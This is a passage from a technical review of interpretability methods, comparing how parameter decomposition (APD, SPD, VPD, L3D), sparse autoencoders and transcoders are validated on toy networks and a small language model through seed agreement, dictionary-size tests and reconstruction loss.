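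The two methods disagreed on the second matrix, $W_\text{out}$, where the neurons' shared use matters. APD divided it into 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) read as one component of rank 50. They had not known beforehand which answer to expect. They prefer SPD's answer because its parts match the network's neuron contributions better, don't mix in second features and fit their theory of circuits in superposition. They attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen $k$. These are reasonable grounds, but for $W_\text{out}$ the experiment compares the two methods only with each other, not with a known mechanism.

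SPD's decomposition also depended on the importance weight. When the weight was too low, several subcomponents of $W_\text{in}$ were active for a single feature. When it was too high, $W_\text{out}$ split into about one subcomponent per feature, much like in APD's decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) could reject the high setting without knowing the mechanisms, because that setting also pushed the importances well below 1 and raised the reconstruction error. For other networks, they suggest choosing settings that recover any mechanisms already known. This is sensible, but a mechanism used to choose the settings is no longer an independent test.

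Two further networks spread the same kind of computation over several layers:

- The two-layer network has 100 features and 25 neurons in each layer. APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two features than in the one-layer network. SPD found one set of subcomponents per feature, with neuron contributions that were slightly too large for reasons the researchers do not understand.
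- The three-layer network has 102 features and 17 neurons in each layer. SPD matched the contributions closely, while APD struggled with anything deeper than two layers.

In both networks, SPD again treated the output matrices as a single component, spread across the layers. The results varied with the random seed, unlike those for the toy model of superposition. Because SPD returns pieces of single matrices, the researchers grouped the pieces by hand, using their knowledge of which feature each one served.

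### The dispute over compressed computation

Braun and colleagues called the 100-feature task "compressed computation" because they were not sure it was computation in superposition. In computation in superposition, a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, relying on only a few of those functions being needed at once. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to an unintended property of its design.

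The random feature directions are not exactly at right angles. When the residual stream carries the input $x$ to the output, a little of each feature leaks into the others, so the output receives $(I-M)x$ instead of $x$, where $M$ is a matrix of small leaks. Since the target is $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the neurons have to supply

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx.$$

They therefore have two jobs, computing the ReLUs and correcting the leaks. The question is which of the two accounts for the low error.

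Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target, which let them vary $M$. With the leaks at their original size, they reproduced the earlier results. With $M=0$ and sparse inputs, the network did no better than the simple solution that ignores half the features, which has an average error of 0.0833 per feature. The network's advantage over that solution grew with $M$ up to a point. A network trained with the leaks lost its advantage as soon as the researchers continued its training without them, so the advantage depended on the leaks being present, not just on their helping training find a better solution. The network has 50 neurons, and their read and write directions lay mostly among the 50 strongest directions of $M$.

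There is strong evidence that the advantage comes from correcting leaks, but Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the network corrects them. A hand-built solution based on $M$ beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes from this that beating a baseline's loss doesn't establish how a network computes, and that the mechanism also needs to be checked.

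This undermines the claim that the network's correct parameter decomposition is known. SPD's parts still sum to the weights and match the network's neuron contributions. But "compute the ReLU of feature $i$" no longer fully describes what the neurons do for that feature, and the network is not the example of computation in superposition that the researchers had hoped to test their methods on.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found a way to train a network that likely computes in superposition. They removed the residual connection, which eliminated the leaks, and trained the network to lower the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power heavily penalizes ignoring any feature. Suppose a network can make errors of 1 and 0 on two features, or of 0.7 on both. The squared errors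 add up to 1 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, while the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48.

The network learned only half of the 100 features when trained with the squared error, but learned all of them about equally well with the fourth power. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output matrix maps each set back to its feature. When they moved one feature's neuron values onto another feature's set of the same size, the strongest output was always the second feature. Given the sets, a description with only three adjustable numbers reached 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features.

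Parameter decomposition lacked this sort of test case, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they will use it to test APD, SPD and other interpretability methods. The output matrix will be more informative than the input matrix. In the input matrix, an absent feature still multiplies its column by zero, so splitting the matrix into columns would again give one removable part per feature.

### Components defined by gradients

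A different method comes closer to testing mechanisms that share weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, introduced L3D, which decomposes gradients instead of the weights themselves. L3D takes an input, picks another at random and measures the distance $D$ between the network's two outputs. The gradient $\nabla_W D$ says how fast that distance would change if each weight changed. L3D then learns a set of directions in parameter space such that a few of them can rebuild each gradient:

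$$\nabla_W D\approx V^\text{out}\Lambda V^\text{in}\,\nabla_W D.$$

$V^\text{in}$ measures how much of each direction the gradient contains, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest 10% of these values across a batch and sets the others to zero, and $V^\text{out}$ turns the rest back into a gradient. The directions don't have to sum to the network's weights.

On the toy model of superposition, L3D found the five expected directions, although it rebuilt the gradients with an error of 19%. A harder test used a network with 10 inputs that had to output fixed mixtures of them, $y=Ax$, through a hidden layer of five. Every output depends on every input, so the weights leading to one output carry information about all ten inputs, and the mechanisms overlap. L3D found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. Estimates of the entries of $A$ based on these directions agreed well with the true values ($r^2=0.92$).

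This partly answers the objection that the test networks are too easy to divide. But it does not test weight linearity, because L3D does not require its directions to sum to the network's weights.

The other two networks show that reconstruction error is a poor measure of correctness. One had 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in each group always switched on together, so the researchers expected six mechanisms of rank five. Given eight directions, L3D used six, one for each group. But rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five directions, so the true rank could not be determined from the error.

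The other network had four hidden layers and squared each of its five inputs. L3D again found one direction per input, this time with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of that error to the 10% limit, which with five directions allows an average of only half a direction per sample. When they gave L3D only three directions, it found the mechanisms for three inputs and missed the other two.

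Chrisman and colleagues also shifted the squaring network's weights along single directions. This mainly changed the outputs for the matching input, but large shifts affected other outputs too. L3D relies on gradients, as APD's attributions do, and the researchers acknowledge that gradients may be misleading in networks whose outputs respond less smoothly to weight changes.

### A small transformer

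*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to attention. Its toy transformer has two layers with one attention head each. The input is 64 tokens, including a special token that occurs once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first occurrence. The first layer must record, at the position after the first occurrence, that the previous token was the special one. At the final position, the second layer must then find the position with that record and copy its token.

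SPD found one subcomponent in each of the query, key and value matrices of the first layer, and one in each of the second layer's query and key matrices. These subcomponents were active mostly at the positions where the two steps should happen. The second layer's value matrix, which copies the token's identity, had 11 subcomponents, about five of them active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more than one subcomponent because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. When they withheld position information from the query that performs the first step, its attention to the special token dropped from 1.0 to 0.09, as the expected mechanism implies.

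The task determines that there must be two steps and where they take place, but not which vectors in the weights carry them out, so there are no known vectors to calculate an MMCS against. Christensen and Smith say that it is hard to establish the true mechanisms even of toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations. The reconstruction error was very low, about 0.0001, but they measured it using the importances themselves as masks. They had also trained on the same kind of run, so the score may be uninformative, as Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) warned for VPD.

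Christensen and Smith also applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, including a few in the first MLP layer that were active only for one athlete's name. Suppressing those few lowered the probability of that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. GPT-2 small has no known mechanisms to compare the subcomponents with.

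With so little data, Christensen and Smith often found that SPD created a small new circuit and marked the model's original mechanism as unimportant. The new circuit was written into components that the two sentences did not otherwise need, typically in the last layer. The components could still sum to the model's weights, as in the earlier example of specialists and a filler. To make such circuits harder to form, Christensen and Smith replaced only some of the layers with their decomposed versions in each training run, so that a new circuit could not rely on the rest of the decomposed model.

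### A grouping test with its criteria fixed in advance

Researchers who know the right answer can adjust a method until it finds that answer. Fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the results can limit this. Mayner did so in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* for the step that groups subcomponents into full components. The write-up names both Mayner and Goodfire, the company behind VPD, so it is not an independent check.

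VPD groups subcomponents that tend to be important on the same inputs, a tendency Mayner calls coactivation. He predicted that Fisher cosine, which compares subcomponents by their effects on the output as estimated from their gradients, would do better. He also decided in advance to count a comparison only if coactivation itself worked, meaning that it scored at least 0.60 at telling pairs from the same mechanism apart from other pairs, where 0.5 is chance.

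The test used 20 decompositions of residual MLPs like those above, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and about 0 for a random grouping. Grouping by coactivation scored 0.992 on average and grouping by Fisher cosine scored −0.012, so the prediction failed. K-FAC, a more elaborate gradient-based measure, scored 0.248.

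The test was easy for coactivation, though, partly because the method was given the correct number of groups. In the networks that Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) decomposed, each feature is also present on only 1% of inputs, independently of the others, so pieces that serve different features are rarely active together. Real mechanisms may occur together much more often. For VPD, the scores cover only the matrices that feed the neurons, because Mayner excluded all ten output matrices after they failed a quality check.

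The result was reversed on a second benchmark of 27 decompositions with planted groups, where Fisher cosine scored 0.361 and coactivation about 0. Under the rule fixed in advance, this did not count as a win for Fisher cosine, because coactivation had scored 0.474 on the pairs test and so failed to qualify as a working baseline. Mayner therefore could not claim a success that he had not predicted in this form. But the benchmark does show that coactivation can fail entirely even when there are definite groups to find.

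Mayner had planned to finish with the 67-million-parameter language model, whose mechanisms nobody knows. His original protocol required that no document appear in both the data for choosing settings and the data for testing, but the dataset didn't record which document each text came from. He therefore wrote a new protocol before calculating any test results. The new protocol compared groupings by how few groups had to be switched on for the model to keep its predictions. Coactivation again did better than the gradient-based measures, and its groups mattered more for closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. However, removing coactivation's groups also disrupted unrelated text more than removing the gradient-based measures' groups did.

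## Repeated runs with different seeds and dictionary sizes

Researchers can decompose a network twice and compare the results even when nobody knows its mechanisms. The second run can use a different random seed, which sets the parts' initial values, or a different number of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) tried both changes with VPD on their language model, and other researchers have tried both with SAEs.

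### How far VPD runs agree

The seed study uses mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), the score from the toy tests, but matches each part with the most similar part in another run instead of with a known mechanism. VPD learns from the model's final output, so Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) compared it with transcoders that also learn from that output. They also scored transcoders trained in the usual way, which rewards accurate activations at each layer.

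| What the score compares | Training target | MMCS between seeds | MMCS before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD write vectors | Final output | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read vectors | Final output | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one parts | Final output | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD grouped components | Final output | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoder | Final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Final output | 0.35 | – |
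| Per-layer transcoder | Local activations | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Local activations | 0.61 | – |

VPD's vectors agree slightly better across seeds than those of transcoders trained on the same target, and much less well than those of per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. The comparison is loose because each transcoder has only one score, even though its latents have both read and write vectors. The comparable VPD score is 0.48 if the transcoder score covers only write vectors, and 0.28 if it covers both. The 0.28 is lower than any transcoder's score.

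Whole parts score lower than their vectors for an arithmetic reason. The cosine of two matrices treats each matrix as one long list of entries, and for rank-one matrices it factors into two cosines:

$$\cos(UV^\top,\,U'V'^\top)=\frac{(U\cdot U')(V\cdot V')}{\|U\|\,\|U'\|\,\|V\|\,\|V'\|}=\cos(U,U')\,\cos(V,V').$$

The cosine between two parts is the product of the cosines between their write vectors and between their read vectors, so cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.48. Multiplying also lowers the level expected by chance, from 0.13 to 0.01, so the 0.28 is not a worse result than the 0.48.

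If the vector scores ignore sign, the averages also imply that some parts match across runs more closely than others. The rank-one score could be at most 0.25 if every part had the average read and write cosines, but it is 0.28. Many parts must also resemble a part in the other run without being the same part. If every part were either an exact copy or a chance match, about 27% would have to be exact copies to give 0.28, and the write vectors would then score about 0.37, not 0.48.

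If the table's averages include subcomponents that aren't needed for any input, which made up about three quarters of the main run, agreement among the remaining subcomponents is probably higher than the table suggests. However, the untrained scores are a weak baseline. The parts of any two decompositions must sum to nearly the same matrix, so they tend to write along the directions in which that matrix writes strongly, whether or not they share mechanisms. Comparing two arbitrary exact splits of each trained matrix would give a better baseline.

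Grouping the subcomponents into components raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. Some increase is expected because larger groups are closer to the whole network. If each run put everything into one group, the two groups would match almost perfectly. Grouping also adds disagreement between runs because its search is partly random.

The training target makes the largest difference in the table. The per-layer transcoder scores 0.81 when trained to predict each layer's output but only 0.44 when trained to preserve the model's final output. The second target is a looser constraint, because an error in one layer does no harm if later layers don't use it or correct it. VPD is under the same looser constraint, and its error on the hidden activations was 0.41, against 0.33 in a run trained to reduce that error directly. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) don't consider this a fault, because they think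 a perfect reconstruction of the activations would include interference that doesn't affect the output. A method can therefore score higher on agreement by fitting things its designers would rather leave out.

### Larger dictionaries

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dictionary size by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of the main run. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs kept between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, and sparsity and reconstruction were roughly the same across runs. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main run uses a different criterion, an average importance above one in a million.) In contrast, transcoders used nearly all of their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or about 32,000.

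Free ablation should produce this result, since a surplus specialist part would disturb the output whenever a mask switched it on. The result is also good evidence that the number of subcomponents VPD keeps does not depend on how many the user supplies, at least when the user supplies more than enough. Even the smallest run began with 19,456 subcomponents, nearly three times as many as it kept. The study does not cover runs with too few subcomponents, which might have to merge mechanisms.

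It also doesn't show that 7,000 is a property of the network, because the frequency penalty also affects the count. The transcoders had no comparable penalty for additional latents, since they kept a fixed average number active whatever the dictionary size. The penalties may therefore explain part of the difference between the methods. Varying VPD's dictionary size while using the importances themselves as masks would show how much, because this would remove free ablation but keep the penalties.

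Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD. Their claim is limited to extra capacity, since SPD did split mechanisms when the importance weight was too high.

The number of live parts could stay constant across sizes even if the parts themselves changed or some of them split, so Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) matched parts between runs of different sizes. They counted two parts as a match if their write vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. For VPD, they used the second matrix of each MLP. A part with several matches in the larger run may have split there. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% between the smallest and largest VPD runs.

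The 57.0% is fairly strong evidence of splitting, because unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.5. The 2.7% is much weaker evidence against splitting, because a part counts as not split whether it has one match in the other run or none. In the seed study, the best match for a VPD write vector had an average cosine of 0.48, already below the 0.5 threshold. That average may not hold for the MLP matrices alone, but it suggests that many parts had no match.

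The share of matched parts that have several matches would be more informative than the 2.7%, which is a share of all parts in the small VPD run. If only 10% of all parts had any match in the large run, more than a quarter of the matched parts would have several. If 90% had a match, 3% of the matched parts would have several. Counting matches the same way between two VPD runs of equal size would provide a baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say the qualitative result holds for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which helps, since far more parts should have a match at 0.3.

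The figure is also partly redundant with the finding that the number of live VPD parts stays about constant. The larger transcoder has eight times as many live latents as the smaller one, so every latent could split. The larger VPD run has about as many live parts as the smaller one, so widespread splitting would require other parts to disappear or merge.

Comparing write vectors can also miss a split. If a part divides into four pieces that keep its read vector but write in four perpendicular directions with equal strength, each piece's write vector has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 with the original's and fails the test. Comparing the inputs on which the parts matter would be more direct. If a part has split, the positions where it was important should be divided among the pieces.

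### The record of sparse autoencoders

There is more evidence on SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by read vectors and once by write vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

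Adding more runs reduced the disagreement only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that each new run will still find latents that no earlier run had found. Increasing the dictionary size or the number of active latents lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

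Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of accuracy. The nearest latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features that the model uses.

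Other SAEs agree far better across seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and an older type of SAE that penalises latent values instead of keeping the $k$ largest. One of those studies, by Leask and others, is best known for arguing that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis, but it bases that argument on other evidence. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), Leask's group showed that latents change with dictionary size and used a second SAE to break latents down into more specific ones. SAEs of one size can therefore agree closely across seeds even though SAEs of another size learn a different set of latents.

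Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, because work that reuses or steers a latent may otherwise depend on chance details of a single run. Their score pairs latents from two runs one to one and averages the cosines between the paired write vectors, ignoring sign. SAEs with 16,384 latents that kept only the $k$ largest activations scored about 0.80 on Pythia 160M.

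Paulo and Belrose found 42% overlap on this same model, and the choice of score explains only part of the difference between their result and Song and colleagues'. In one pair of Song and colleagues' runs, about 83% of the matched latents had a cosine of 0.58 or more. Song and colleagues used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, a different location in the model and a looser test that ignored read vectors. They also searched over training settings and kept the ones with the highest agreement, so their result shows that high agreement is possible but not that it is typical. The VPD seed study does not report searching for settings that maximize agreement.

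In SAEs, rarer latents tend to differ more between runs. In one comparison of two runs, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. They reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which some features were much more common than others and the dictionary was too small for all of them. Common groups of features received more than their proportional share of latents. In one test, a group twice as common as another received about two and a half times as many. Rare features had too few latents, so different runs represented them differently. A seed study of VPD could test for the same pattern by averaging the cosines separately for common and rare subcomponents.

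Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent from one run reappeared in the other 95, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). Most of the functional signal was in the stable latents. Removing unstable latents did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower frequency.

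The unstable latents did not recur individually across runs, but together they occupied a similar region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that runs with different seeds often find different sets of directions within the same region. In a synthetic test with known features, the SAEs likewise recovered the region that the features spanned, but not the features themselves. In GPT-2 the region had an effective size of about 60% of all the available dimensions, so finding it again is much weaker agreement than finding the same latents.

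### Two explanations of disagreement

Training may be failing to find the one correct set of parts, or many different sets may be equally correct. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) lean towards the second possibility, suggesting that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all mechanistically faithful. They are unsure how much weight the seed scores deserve. They argue that neural networks learn well partly because many different solutions work equally well, so a network may not have a single correct decomposition either.

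The many solutions found in training are different settings of the weights, whereas VPD divides one fixed setting, so they don't by themselves show that VPD has many solutions. Still, if the model's output barely depends on the weights in some direction, one part can gain a large amount in that direction and another can lose it without any ablation test detecting the change. Cosine similarity counts every weight equally, so two parts that do the same thing to real activations could still have a low cosine similarity.

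The score Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) used to compare attention heads could check for this. It weights each direction by how much the model's activations vary along it. If the seed scores rose sharply under the same weighting, most of the disagreement would lie in weights that hardly matter on real inputs.

Different runs can also find different decompositions when every direction matters. For example, if inputs are spread equally over the two axes and the two diagonals, the matrix with 5 and 3 on its diagonal has six exact decompositions that tie for the sparsest. Two of these are the axis split and the diagonal split. If one run finds the first and another finds the second, their rank-one parts have an MMCS of only 0.49. More training would not bring the runs together, because neither decomposition can be made sparser while staying exact.

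There are signs that the decomposition's training falls short on the language model. A long adversarial search pushed the output of the main run far from the original model's, so that run does not yet count as one of many faithful decompositions. SPD's runs agreed with one another on the toy model of superposition, where the mechanisms were known and easy to separate. For SAEs, both Paulo and Belrose and Song and colleagues found more overlap between runs after longer training.

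The two explanations predict different results if the optimisation improves. Researchers could train several VPD runs for longer and with stronger adversaries, then compare the seed scores at each level of adversarial error. If the runs came to agree as the error fell, the earlier disagreement would have been a failure to find the right parts. If several runs still disagreed despite having equal sparsity and a very small error under the same fresh adversarial search, that would be strong evidence for many equally faithful sets of parts.

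It would also help to start new runs from the final parts of earlier ones. If runs A and B end with the same loss, one new run could start from A's parts and another from B's, both with stronger training. If each new run keeps the parts it started with, both sets are probably stable solutions. If both move to a third set with a lower loss, neither A nor B had converged. Equal losses alone would not distinguish these cases, because two runs can stall at the same loss with different parts.

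It would also help to add up the important parts from each run on a given input and compare the resulting weights. If these sums are nearly equal on every input, the runs identify the same weights as being in use and differ only in how they divide them. This happens with the identity layer in SPD's toy networks, where any two pieces that sum to the identity are both active on almost every input. The sums differ in the example of the axes and diagonals. On an input along the first axis, the axis split uses only the part that multiplies by 5, while the diagonal split uses the whole matrix. Such runs would give different accounts of the computation, even though both produce the right output.

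If a single true set of parts exists, the seed scores limit how close a run can be to it. A cosine of 0.28 between two parts corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. Their angles to a true part must add up to at least 74 degrees, so at least one of them is 37 degrees or more from it, a cosine of at most 0.80. If the two runs are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the two parts' cosines with the true part multiply to 0.28, so each is about 0.53. These figures apply to a part with the average score, and parts that recur exactly across seeds are not subject to the limit. The figures also assume that cosine is the right measure of closeness, which it may not be, given the inert weights.

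### What agreement leaves open

High agreement does not limit error in this way, because runs with different seeds still share the same data and loss and can make the same mistake. Singular value decomposition returns the same parts on every run when the singular values differ, even if a different split would suit the data better. The loss for Olah's transcoder would have favoured a spurious latent for the repeated input under any seed. Well-optimised runs of parameter decomposition should likewise agree on the misleading split of the absolute-value network whenever it scores better than the natural one.

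Runs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Researchers had matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that these SAEs had all started from the same seed. They think the successful matches likely depend on this.

Agreement between runs can fall even when every true feature has been found. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 known features. The best matches to the known features had an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. With more latents than features, several latents can be good matches for one feature, and different runs learn different ones. The comparison with the known features also averages over only the best 80 latents, whereas the comparison between runs includes all 160. When the dictionary was much too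 small, with 80 latents for 800 features, the match to the known features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs fell to 0.60.

Song and colleagues argue for reporting consistency, though they accept that it is no substitute for faithfulness. A researcher who wants to publish a claim about a particular subcomponent needs to know whether another run would produce a similar one. VPD's rank-one score of 0.28 means that another run often wouldn't, whichever explanation of the disagreement is right. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) agree that consistency is desirable when all else is equal, but rank it below mechanistic faithfulness, which they test by ablation.

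## Comparisons of reconstruction quality and sparsity

Most comparisons of decomposition methods measure reconstruction, not agreement between runs. Researchers keep only the parts that a method marks as active on each input, run the network and measure how much worse its predictions become. Keeping fewer parts makes the description of the computation shorter but usually less accurate. One method therefore improves on another if it loses less accuracy for the same number of active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) compared VPD with transcoders in this way on their 67-million-parameter language model.

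### How much of the model VPD preserves

The measure is prediction loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The table shows how the loss depends on which subcomponents stay in the model's 24 weight matrices. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder.

| What stays in the model | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
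|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

On average, 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents (2.1%) have an importance above 0 at a given position. That is eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. The last layer has 92 of these subcomponents, while the second has only 19. Together, the 205 subcomponents contain 1% to 3% as many numbers as the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed.

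Keeping only these parts raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth. Random masks, which on average keep about half of each part that VPD labels unimportant, raise the loss by only 0.13. The parts labeled unimportant must still contribute something, because otherwise removing them would barely change the loss. The damage under adversarial masks also showed this.

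These losses can also be expressed as pretraining compute recovered, the share of the original model's training it took to first reach the same loss. The original reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so the version with only the important parts predicts text about as well as the original did at that stage. Small increases in loss lower this measure sharply because the loss falls slowly late in training. An increase of just 0.01 over the original's final loss lowers the compute recovered by 17.6%.

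The estimate of 11.8% for the equivalent amount of training is also probably too high. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, falls during a run, and much of the improvement in loss tends to come as it falls. After 11.8% of the training, the learning rate was still close to its peak. A new model trained for that long with its own complete schedule would probably reach a loss below 2.94.

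Few researchers report this measure, and Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) know of only one other figure, 10% for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8% to 27% while replacing every layer. Its large apparent advantage is uncertain because the two models differ enormously in size, and the researchers caution that the comparison assumes both were trained with similar efficiency. The small model that VPD decomposed was trained on about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 per weight, so its loss curve was probably flat near the end. The flatter the curve, the more training compute a given increase in loss corresponds to.

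Prediction loss can also stay the same when a model's behaviour changes. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at two positions, and the reduced model gives it 0.25 at one and 1 at the other. The average loss is 0.69 for both models, but the KL divergence from the original model's predictions would reveal the difference.

### Counting active parts

To compare with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in prediction loss, or degradation. They trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with about 4,000 or 32,000 latents. They used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of latents active across a batch, and set that number to 8, 16, 32 or 64.

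The methods use different kinds of parts, so the researchers counted active parts in three ways. The simplest is to count them per module, where a module is one transcoder or one weight matrix. This makes VPD look sparser than it is, because VPD needs parts from two matrices to reconstruct one MLP. It does the same for the CLT, whose latents write to several layers. Counting the active parts used to reconstruct each MLP corrects for both problems. The third method counts the individual numbers that make up the active parts, because a VPD subcomponent is larger than a PLT latent.

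Even if every method has 16 active parts per module, the parts differ in size between methods. A PLT latent has a read vector and a write vector of 768 numbers each. A CLT latent has one read vector and a separate write vector for its own layer and for each later layer. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP matrix has one vector of 768 numbers and one of 3,072.

| Method | Per module | Per MLP reconstruction | Numbers in active parts, all four layers |
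|---|---|---|---|
| PLT | 16 | 16 | 98,304 |
| CLT | 16 | 40 on average | 172,032 |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 491,520 |

Methods with equal sparsity on the simplest count can therefore differ by a factor of five on the last one. On all three counts, including the one least favourable to it, VPD had lower degradation at a given sparsity than transcoders trained in the usual way, to predict each layer's output. Its advantage over these transcoders therefore does not depend on which count is used.

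All three counts leave out the MLP's neurons. The active subcomponents of the first matrix write to the 3,072 neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinearity to the total, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on which others are active. A transcoder latent has its own nonlinearity and then adds its write vector to the output. Sixteen subcomponents could therefore be harder to understand together than sixteen latents. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) prefer the account with fewer objects only on the assumption that the objects involve similar amounts of machinery, and they have only preliminarily studied how subcomponents interact at the neurons.

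### Transcoders trained on the final output

VPD is trained on the model's final output, so comparing final predictions gave it an advantage over transcoders trained on each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) therefore also tested transcoders trained on the final output using the same KL divergence as VPD.

This raises a question about what each transcoder should read when several are in place. The researchers used three modes, both in training and in evaluation:

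- In clean-input mode, each transcoder reads the residual stream from an undisturbed run of the original model.
- In error-propagating mode, each transcoder reads a residual stream that already contains the errors of the transcoders before it.
- In single-layer mode, one transcoder replaces one MLP and the rest of the model stays intact.

The results for PLTs and VPD were as follows. CLTs showed the same pattern.

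| Decomposition | Degradation in its training mode | Degradation in another mode |
|---|---|---|
| PLT, clean-input training | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, error-propagating |
| PLT, error-propagating training | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, clean-input |
| PLT, single-layer training | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, all four inserted together |
| VPD, importance above 0 | – | 0.32 to 0.42 across all three modes |

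VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders run as they did in training. The clean-input PLT had a degradation of about 0.23 with 16 active latents per layer and 0.18 with 32, compared with VPD's 0.42. But the same kind of transcoder performed badly in error-propagating mode. A degradation of 2.9 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to about one eighteenth of its original value, while a degradation of 0.42 means that it falls by about a third.

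### Why the transcoders break

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) conclude that the transcoders learned to make up for one another's errors instead of approximating the MLPs they replaced. For example, suppose the first MLP adds 10 to the residual stream and the second adds half of what it reads, for a total of 15, but the first transcoder adds only 9. In clean-input mode, the second transcoder still reads the correct 10. If it matched its MLP, it would add 5, for a total of 14. Training on the final output rewards it for adding 6 instead, which brings the total to 15.

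The second transcoder now multiplies its input by 0.6, although the MLP it replaces multiplies by 0.5. In single-layer mode, with the first MLP restored, the total is 16. In error-propagating mode, its input is 9 and it adds 5.4, for a total of 14.4. It is exact only in the mode in which it learned to compensate. Real transcoders handle hundreds of dimensions and select among thousands of latents, so their errors can be far larger.

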